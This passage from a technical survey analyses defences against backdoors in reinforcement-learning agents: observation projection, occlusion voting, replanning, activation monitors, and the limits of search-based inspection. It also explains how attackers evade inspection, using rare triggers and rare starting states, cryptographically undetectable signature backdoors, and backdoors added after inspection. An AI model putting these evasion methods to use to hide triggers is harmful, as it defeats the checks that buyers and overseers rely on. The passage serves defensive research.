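The difference is larger in Breakout. The text gives 600 simulated steps per correction. If the trigger appears in 20% of the frames, an episode of 550 steps needs about 110 corrections, or 66,000 simulated steps, compared with about 50,000 for BIRD's entire repair. The table lists more simulations per correction, which would raise the total for one episode to 110,000. The budgets for Pong and Breakout appear to have been swapped in either the text or the table.

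### Removing the trigger from the observation

If the trigger is a mark in the observation, the defender can try to delete the mark before the agent sees it. Provable Defense, by Bharti and colleagues, does this without a simulator or knowledge of the trigger. It relies on normal observations varying in some ways and hardly at all in others. In Breakout, for example, the ball and the paddle move, but a corner of the screen may always look the same.

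An observation with $D$ numbers is a point in a $D$-dimensional space. The defender collects $n$ observations from an environment without triggers and calculates the directions in which they vary most. The first $d$ of these directions, $\hat{u}_1,\ldots,\hat{u}_d$, span the "safe subspace". During use, the defender replaces each observation $s$ by its projection,

$$\text{Proj}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \hat{u}_i \hat{u}_i^\top s,$$

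which keeps the part of $s$ that lies in the safe subspace and deletes the rest. Suppose an observation has two numbers and the second is always 0 in normal play. If an attacker changes the observation from (3, 0) to (3, 5), the projection turns it back into (3, 0).

This works perfectly only if the whole trigger lies outside the safe subspace, and Bharti and colleagues assume that it does. They also assume that the policy is smooth, so that its action probabilities change by at most $L$ times the change in the observation, and that triggered observations have an average size of at most $B$. The loss compared with the best possible return then satisfies

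$$V^* - V_{\text{projected}} \leq \frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i=d+1}^{D}\lambda_i} + \varepsilon,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of normal observations in direction $i$. The first term is the price of deleting directions that carried some useful information. The second, $\varepsilon$, comes from estimating the subspace with limited data. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

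$$n \geq \frac{C\, d\, B^2 L^2 K^4 \lVert\Sigma\rVert^2}{\delta_*^2 (1-\gamma)^4 \varepsilon^2}\left(D + \log\frac{2}{\delta}\right).$$

Here $C$ is a constant, $K$ limits how extreme normal observations can be, $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, and $\delta_* = \lambda_d - \lambda_{d+1}$ is the difference in variance between the least variable direction kept and the most variable one deleted. When this difference is small, the two directions are hard to tell apart, so the defender needs more data.

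The formula is little use for planning an inspection. A Breakout observation has $D$ = 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 numbers. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the return can't exceed 100. For $\varepsilon = 1$, the factors $D/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ alone come to almost 3 trillion observations. The first term can also make the bound meaningless. If $L$ is 1 and the deleted directions have a total variance of only 0.0001, the bound allows a loss of 100, the maximum possible return.

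In practice the method needs far less data. In a boxing game, where an observation is 32 bytes of memory, Bharti and colleagues used a byte that is always zero in normal play as the trigger. The method restored the agent's performance with at most 24 clean observations. In Breakout, where the trigger was a 6×6 patch, it needed tens of thousands of observations, each from a separate episode. About twice as many also worked when some came from the same episode.

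The defender also has to choose $d$. If $d$ is too small, the projection deletes things the agent needs to see, and if it is too large, part of the trigger gets through. Bharti and colleagues chose it by looking for a sharp drop in the variances. They kept 24 of 32 directions in the boxing game and about 20,000 in Breakout.

Projecting such large observations takes a lot of computation. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors* (2024), a post on the computer security blog Bentham's Gaze, names this as the method's drawback. When Yu and colleagues timed 1,000 episodes of Atari games, the projection increased the running time from about 14 minutes to 77. Small observations avoid the problem. In *ORAN-DEFEND*, which applies the same method to radio controllers, an observation has 160 numbers and the safe subspace has 20 dimensions, so each projection takes only about 6,400 multiplications.

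Yu and colleagues also found that the projection harmed play when no trigger was present, lowering the Breakout score from 445 to 212 and the Space Invaders score from 722 to 282. They may have used too little clean data. In their timing test, they estimated the subspace from only 10 episodes of up to 2,000 steps, and successive frames of a game are very similar. If they used the same amount for the scores, the projection probably removed much of the information the agent needed.

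Projection doesn't suit action-sequence triggers. An opponent's raised arm is a real part of the game, and an agent that can't see the movement may play worse against every opponent. Projection also fails against a mark that resembles normal observations.

### Finding a patch by covering parts of the screen

Plan2Cleanse must locate a patch before correcting the agent. It uses the voting procedure described earlier, covering each of the frame's 49 cells of 12×12 pixels in turn. Each frame requires 50 queries, one for the original and 49 for the altered versions, so screening 1,000 frames takes 50,000 queries but no simulator.

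Chen and colleagues tested this on four patterns of 4×4 pixels. The patch appeared in about 100 of the 1,000 frames.

| Pattern | Frames that gave a vote | Votes for the correct cell | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sign | 62 | 44 | 71% |
| Cross | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| Checkerboard | 64 | 60 | 94% |
| Square | 15 | 14 | 93% |

The correct cell won every time, although the square got few votes. A frame with the patch adds no vote if the agent would have chosen the planted action anyway, or if covering some other cell also changes the action.

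The method works best if the patch fits inside one cell, which a 4×4 patch at a random position would do only about 60% of the time. If the patch crosses a cell boundary, covering either of two cells might disable it, and the method would then discard the frame. An inspector can guard against this by repeating the screening with the grid shifted by half a cell in each direction.

Once the inspector knows which cell contains the trigger, the defender could keep that cell covered all the time, which may be a simpler remedy than replanning. The screening assumes that the agent returns to its normal action when the trigger is covered. Covering the cell requires no simulator and hides about 2% of the picture. Chen and colleagues didn't test this, so their results don't show whether replanning works any better in the Atari games.

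### Atari results compared

Chen and colleagues compared replanning with Provable Defense, BIRD and Neural Cleanse. Neural Cleanse is an older method from image classification that reconstructs a trigger patch and then retrains the network. The table shows average scores.

| Method | Pong, trigger | Pong, no trigger | Breakout, trigger | Breakout, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.033 | 1.000 | 16.25 | 22.93 |
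| Neural Cleanse | −0.037 | 0.867 | 6.45 | 8.22 |
| BIRD | 0.960 | 0.960 | 19.90 | 19.90 |
| Provable Defense | 0.973 | 0.973 | 21.46 | 21.46 |
| Plan2Cleanse | 0.950 | 1.000 | 20.50 | 22.93 |

In Pong, Provable Defense, replanning and BIRD each recovered about 95% to 97% of the lost score. In Breakout, Provable Defense recovered 78%, replanning 64% and BIRD 55%. Neural Cleanse made the agent perform worse than it did with no repair. Replanning was the only method that did not reduce the agent's performance when the trigger was absent, because the planner never started in that case.

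BIRD's scores and their standard deviations are identical with and without the trigger. This is surprising for a retrained network, which would have to ignore the patch in every decision. Identical scores make sense for Provable Defense because it can delete the patch completely, so the agent sees the same picture in both cases.

The size of the patch in Pong is also unclear. The paper describes it as 3×3, but the unrepaired agent's score matches the one given elsewhere for a 4×4 patch. The size matters because replanning was less effective against larger patches, raising the score to 0.993 with a 3×3 patch, 0.950 with a 4×4 patch and 0.753 with a 5×5 patch. If the other defences were tested on a 3×3 patch, replanning was tested on a harder case.

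### Correction without a known trigger

BehaviorGuard, the method by Yu and colleagues, corrects actions without needing a simulator or knowledge of the trigger. It records which action the agent takes most often at each time step in clean runs. During use, it measures how far the agent's action probabilities drift from normal. If the drift stays high for five steps in a row, then half the time the method replaces the agent's action with the one recorded for that time step. Yu and colleagues also adapt this procedure for games with several agents.

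The table shows win rates in three competitive games.

| Game | Trigger, no repair | Ordinary retraining | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard | No trigger, no repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 18.3% | 27.7% | 43.6% | 47.2% | 47.8% | 48.7% |
| Sumo, humanoids | 15.9% | 27.8% | 29.3% | 35.8% | 36.6% | 33.0% |
| Run to Goal, ants | 18.8% | 37.4% | 42.4% | 45.2% | 49.7% | 49.9% |

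BehaviorGuard did at least as well as the two methods that retrain the agent on a restored trigger, but its results are hard to explain. The replacement action depends on the clock and ignores the current situation, so in Breakout it should often move the paddle away from the ball. Yet BehaviorGuard scored 518 in Breakout with the trigger, while the unrepaired agent scored 445 without it. Over 1,000 episodes, this difference is too large to be chance. Yu and colleagues attribute scores above the clean level to a regularisation effect. As with replanning, testing a clean agent under the same defence would show how much of the gain is related to the backdoor.

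### Choosing between correction and retraining

A buyer without the weights can only correct the agent while it runs. If the trigger is a mark in the observation and clean data is available, projection is easier because it needs no simulator. If the trigger is a sequence of actions, the buyer can use replanning, which needs a simulator and an earlier search, or BehaviorGuard, which needs clean runs and the agent's action probabilities.

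For a buyer with the weights, the choice between retraining and replanning depends partly on how quickly the agent has to act. A retrained network takes no longer to choose an action than the original did. In the timing test by Yu and colleagues, agents repaired with BIRD or SHINE took 14 minutes to run 1,000 episodes, the same as an unrepaired agent. Replanning delays the agent at every alarm, and an opponent could exploit this by repeatedly making movements that look like part of a trigger. For a robot that has to keep its balance, retraining is the safer choice even if replanning would find better actions.

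Replanning is easier to undo than retraining. A defender can switch the safeguard off or add a newly found trigger to it within minutes, whereas retraining can damage ordinary play in ways that show up only later. A buyer could also use replanning as a temporary measure while retraining the agent. The corrected actions could serve as training data, since PolicyCleanse produces its repair data in much the same way. Chen and colleagues mention training on the planner's results as future work for cases where the weights are available.

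The two repairs differ most when the search has missed the attacker's trigger. Retraining on many pseudo-triggers can still weaken the agent's response to similar sequences, including some the search never found. Replanning gives no protection outside the marked regions. Running the planner at every step would close this gap, but a 500-step humanoid match would then require a million simulated steps.

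A monitor that doesn't need a known trigger could start the planner instead. PolicyGuard, by Guo and Huang, raises alarms but doesn't suggest replacement actions, which the planner could supply. Against a recent observation-trigger attack on Pong, it detected 75% of the triggered steps. The agent would still carry out its planted action on the other 25%, which might be harmless in Pong but could be enough to make a humanoid fall.

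## What a failed search proves

Suppose an inspector searches an agent from 500 starting states and finds no trigger. The agent may be clean, or it may have a backdoor that this search rarely or never finds. Statistics can quantify how rarely the search would find a backdoor, but whether it could find one at all depends on what the inspector tried and what the attacker knew about the search.

### The bound for 500 searches

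Let $p$ be the chance that one search, from a randomly chosen starting state, finds a trigger in this agent. If $n$ independent searches all fail, a large $p$ becomes implausible. With 95% confidence, $p$ is below the value that solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{which is} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For $n = 500$ the limit is about 0.6%. Lowering it to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 searches.

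A limit of 0.6% is strong evidence against the kinds of backdoor that researchers have tested. The lowest success rate that Guo and colleagues report for PolicyCleanse is 11.6% per seed. At that rate, the probability that all 500 searches would fail is about $2 \times 10^{-27}$.

However, the limit applies only to searches with the same length, budget and failure rule, run from starting states drawn in the same way. It also limits only how often such a search finds the trigger. The inspector can infer little from it about how often an attacker could use the trigger, because the attacker already knows the sequence and doesn't have to search.

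For example, a 25-step sequence for the ant consists of 200 numbers. Suppose a backdoor activates only if 20 particular numbers each fall in the correct half of their range. About one random sequence in a million meets this condition, so an inspector who tried 1,000 random sequences from each of 500 starting states would miss the backdoor 62% of the time. If the condition covered 40 numbers, only about one sequence in a trillion would work. The attacker could perform either trigger equally easily. A guided search would do better only if partly correct sequences lowered the agent's return.

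A failed search should therefore reassure a buyer less if the attacker is likely to know how to evade it. Suppose one in ten agents on a download site has a backdoor. The search never flags a clean agent, and it catches 98% of backdoored agents when the attacker doesn't know how to evade it. If no attackers know how, a failed search lowers the chance that an agent has a backdoor from 10% to about 0.2%. If half of them do, the chance falls only to about 5%, and if all of them do, it stays at 10%.

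### An attacker who knows the method

Guo and colleagues tested PolicyCleanse against an attacker who knew how it works. For each of their four games, they built a Trojan agent as this attacker would. All four agents evaded the search, even with a limit of 5,000 iterations, twice as many as the search had needed to catch every ordinary Trojan agent.

Evasion weakened the attack, which lost more than 19.6% of its effect in every game. The triggered agents also took 14% to 59% more steps to fail. In the three games other than Run to Goal with humanoids, they failed only about as often as benign agents. Guo and colleagues conclude that an attacker may have little incentive to use BackdooRL or its variants against their method.

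This conclusion is reasonable for the three games in which the trigger stopped working, but weaker for the humanoid in Run to Goal. In the original BackdooRL experiments, that agent failed to win 53% of its games without the trigger and 90% with it. Taking 20 points off the second figure leaves 70%, so the trigger would still cause almost half of the original damage. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two papers and the real loss may have been larger.

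An attacker would also compare the weakened attack with what happens to the ordinary one when buyers run the search. Let $q$ be the share of buyers who search, and let $f$ be the share of the damage that survives evasion. The ordinary attack works only on the remaining $1-q$ of buyers, while the evasive one works on all of them at strength $f$. Evasion therefore pays when

$$f > 1 - q.$$

If a trigger designed to evade the search still does half the damage, attackers gain by using it once more than half of buyers search. The incentive to evade PolicyCleanse grows as more buyers adopt it.

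Guo and colleagues also argue that a slower failure gives people more time to notice and take control. The original humanoid took 54 steps to lose in Run to Goal, so an increase of 14% to 59% would bring this to between 62 and 86 steps. If the robot took 50 steps per second, a supervisor would gain at most about 0.6 seconds. The argument is stronger for slow systems, such as a controller that acts once a minute.

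Guo and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced attacks might evade the search and keep their full effect. Guo and Huang later tested hard-coded backdoors that come close to doing so when the buyer can't read the agent's program.

### What a search based on reward can't find

PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse both look for movements by an opponent that make the agent fail within a fixed number of steps. If a backdoor doesn't fit this description, $p$ is zero and running more seeds won't help.

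Some harm doesn't lower the reward, as when an agent reaches its destination on time but leaks information on the way. The failure rule can also miss moderate drops in reward. In the earlier example of the ant's threshold, the agent usually earned 200 points and counted as failing only below −96.5, so a backdoor that reduced its return to zero would go undetected.

The length of the search matters too. A humanoid search of 10 steps would never activate a backdoor that requires a complete 25-step sequence.

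The search must also control the input that carries the trigger. In the running and wrestling games, it controls only the opponent's movements, so it can't find a trigger that is a mark on the floor or a signal from a third player. The inspector has to decide beforehand which parts of the environment an attacker could influence.

Finally, the backdoor may work only from rare starting states. If it needs a state that occurs once in 1,000 matches, 500 random seeds will all miss that state 61% of the time. An attacker who can wait could still use the backdoor, because an agent that plays 1,000 matches a day will reach the state about once a day. If the simulator can start from a chosen state, the inspector should run some of the tests from unusual positions instead of drawing every starting position at random.

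### Watching the network's activations

A trigger can also look like a normal observation, as the missing tile in Breakout does. Vyas and colleagues used this trigger to test the projection from Provable Defense. With 32,768 clean observations and 20,000 dimensions, the projection restored the agent's score when the trigger was a white square in the corner. It didn't help against the missing tile, because that trigger lay within the range of normal observations. Changing the number of dimensions made little difference, and the procedure took several days, longer than training the agent.

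They instead looked inside the network, and tested this approach in a different environment, a small grid where an agent must find the gap in a river of lava and reach a goal. Three extra squares of lava appear elsewhere on the grid. When they line up with the river to form a cross, the backdoored agent walks into the lava. Without the cross, it succeeded about 95% of the time, as did a benign agent.

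Vyas and colleagues first compared the activations of the policy's 256 neurons when the agent could see the cross and when it could see the goal. Many neurons responded differently. They then built a simple detector:

1. Run the agent for 10,000 episodes without the trigger and record the activations of 64 neurons.
2. Set a normal range for each neuron, such as the range between its 2nd and 98th percentiles.
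3. In each new episode, count the activations that fall outside their normal range.
4. Flag the episode if the count exceeds a threshold.

The best version caught 92% of the episodes with a trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of those without one. Its F1 score was 0.94. The area under the curve, which measures how well the count separates the two kinds of episode across all thresholds, is 0.96 in the paper's introduction and 0.98 in its results section.

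These figures are probably optimistic, because Vyas and colleagues tried 720 combinations (nine ways of setting the normal range, each with 80 thresholds), and a defender who has never seen the trigger couldn't tell which one works best. The detector also judges whole episodes, so the figures don't show whether the alarm would come before the agent reached the lava.

Real triggers would also be much rarer than in the test. If one episode in 1,000 contained a trigger, a 3% false alarm rate would mean that only about one alarm in 34 was real. This may be acceptable if an alarm only slows the agent down, but less so if each alarm summons a human operator.

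The detector needs the network's weights or activations, and an environment without triggers. It doesn't need retraining, a simulator that can rewind or any knowledge of the trigger, so an inspector with this access can use it after a search has failed. A buyer without the activations would have to rely on a monitor that uses only the agent's behaviour, such as PolicyGuard.

### Changes after the inspection

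A clean result applies only to the version of the agent that the inspector examined. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* shows that an attacker can add a backdoor to a finished Atari agent without any training data, and that the backdoor evades two leading defences. *UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors that have little effect after training in most tests but grow stronger when the provider deletes certain data on request. A buyer should therefore check that the delivered file is the one the inspector examined, and repeat the search after every change to the weights.

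Training may leave a sign of a backdoor. *Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies 14,664 cases and proposes looking for abnormal sharpness in the loss landscape. Sharpness is how steeply the training error changes when the weights change slightly, so measuring it requires access to the weights.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A search might also fail because of a limit that applies to every possible search. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that such limits exist for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories.

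In their definition, a malicious trainer produces a classifier and a secret key. The key lets the trainer flip the classifier's answer on any input by altering that input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one. A program is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible key.

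The paper gives three constructions, each with its own assumption.

| Construction | Which classifiers | What the inspector may see | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures | Any | Answers to queries | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer of cosines with random weights | Everything, including weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
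| Random ReLU network | One hidden layer of ReLU units with random weights | Everything, including weights and training data | Finding a planted clique in a random graph is hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Modern cryptography depends on such functions, and cryptographers use hard lattice problems to design encryption that should withstand quantum computers. Nobody has proved any of the three assumptions, but disproving one would be a major discovery.

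The first construction adds a signature check to the classifier. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. The check treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the attacker's answer. Finding a trigger without the key would require forging a signature. If a forger had to guess 128 bits correctly, a random guess would succeed with a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-39}$. The limit of 0.6% after 500 failed searches would still be true, but it would not help rule out a trigger.

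Someone who can read the network may notice the signature check, so this construction protects only against inspectors who are limited to queries. The other two withstand a complete inspection. A classifier based on random Fourier features computes

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\left(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\right)\right),$$

where training sets only the output weights $w_i$. The weights $g_i$ and offsets $b_i$ are random numbers. A malicious trainer draws them from a distribution with a hidden pattern, which an efficient program can't distinguish from honest randomness. Adding the key to an input then flips the sign of each cosine, and so flips the answer. The rest of the training is honest.

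With this kind of backdoor, the attacker adds the same key to every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the key by subtraction. The signature version doesn't have this weakness. When the paper appeared, it was an open question whether one backdoor could have both protections. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) has since implemented the cosine version.

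Further training may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any network so that its outputs stay the same but gradient descent, the standard training method, never changes its weights. This applies to the signature backdoor, but whether the other two would survive further training is an open question. A buyer who tried to fine-tune such a network would see that the weights never changed, which should make them suspicious.

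### Does the limit apply to policies?

The proofs concern classifiers, but an Atari policy maps a screen image to one of a few buttons, much as a classifier assigns a label to an image. The signature construction should therefore carry over to observation triggers with little change. A simulator wouldn't help the inspector. PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse are efficient programs that query the policy, so either could find the trigger only by forging a signature.

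It is less clear whether the proof applies to action-sequence triggers. An opponent in a wrestling match would have to write a long, exact code into the target's observations by moving its body, while the target's own movements interfere. The proof doesn't show that this is possible. The radio network is closer to the proof's original setting, because the malicious device sends its measurements straight to the controller.

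The results for inspectors with full access don't carry over in the same way, because they depend on a single hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed. The Trojan agents in the running and wrestling games are recurrent networks that learn all their weights by imitation.

Learning by imitation may rule out this kind of protection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who plant a backdoor only through the labels of training examples. If training on those examples teaches a network to recognise the trigger, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can repeat the training and recover the rule for recognising it. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to plant. In tests on four language models, the attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret rule was learnable. Both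 stayed at chance when the rule came from a hard cryptographic problem.

BackdooRL also teaches its trigger through labelled recordings, so the same reasoning probably applies. Wang and colleagues assumed that a buyer can't find a backdoor hidden in a network's weights. Kaneko's result suggests that a buyer with enough examples could reconstruct the trigger. But after a failed search, the inspector has no examples. A dishonest supplier could also write the backdoor into the weights directly, which Kaneko's result doesn't cover.

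### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer who can't rule out a backdoor can instead use the model in a way that makes a backdoor harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) suggest averaging a classifier's answers over many copies of each input, each with a little noise added. This works if the attacker's change is smaller than the noise. But an attacker who expects the defence can make a larger change, and a trigger such as an opponent standing still for 25 steps changes far more than a few pixels.

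*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) offers a stronger method for some problems. It works out the answer to a suspicious input from the model's answers to other, randomly chosen inputs, instead of relying on its answer to the suspicious one. An attacker can corrupt only a small share of all inputs without making the model visibly inaccurate, so the random ones are probably uncorrupted.

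Suppose the correct output is $2x + 1$ for inputs between 0 and 10, and the attacker has made the model return 50 for every input near 4. The defender needs the correct output for 4, but queries the model at 7 and 9 and gets 15 and 19. The output rises by 2 for each unit of input, so the output for 4 must be $15 - 3 \times 2 = 9$, which is correct. The defender repeats this with other points and takes the median of the estimates, in case some of those points are also corrupt.

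The method needs only queries, and for linear functions it needs no labelled data. The paper extends it to polynomials and, by a different technique, to functions in which a few simple patterns carry most of the information, such as shallow decision trees. The assumption is always about the true answers, not the model that the attacker supplies.

The process amplifies small errors. For a linear function of $d$ inputs, the basic version guarantees an error of at most $\delta$ if the model is accurate to within $\delta/(20d)$ on most inputs. An ant's observation has 122 numbers, so this guarantee requires the model to be about 2,440 times more accurate than the final answer.

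The 2024 paper doesn't deal with policies, and applying the method to them raises other problems as well. We have no reason to think that the best action in a wrestling match is a simple function of the observation, and several actions may be equally good. The method also has to query the policy on random inputs that look like ordinary ones, but changing a wrestler's joint angles at random may produce an impossible pose. A recurrent policy's output also depends on earlier observations.

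Provable Defense is the nearest equivalent for policies, since its projection can also remove a trigger that nobody has found. But it depends on an assumption about the trigger, which the attacker chooses. Goldwasser and colleagues instead make an assumption about something the attacker can't change.

A buyer who outsources only the computing could instead have the supplier prove that it ran an agreed training program. The 2022 paper points out that the buyer would also have to control the random numbers, since an attacker can hide a backdoor by manipulating those alone. Such proofs currently take considerably more computation than the training itself. They also don't help a buyer who relies on the supplier's expertise and so can't specify the program.
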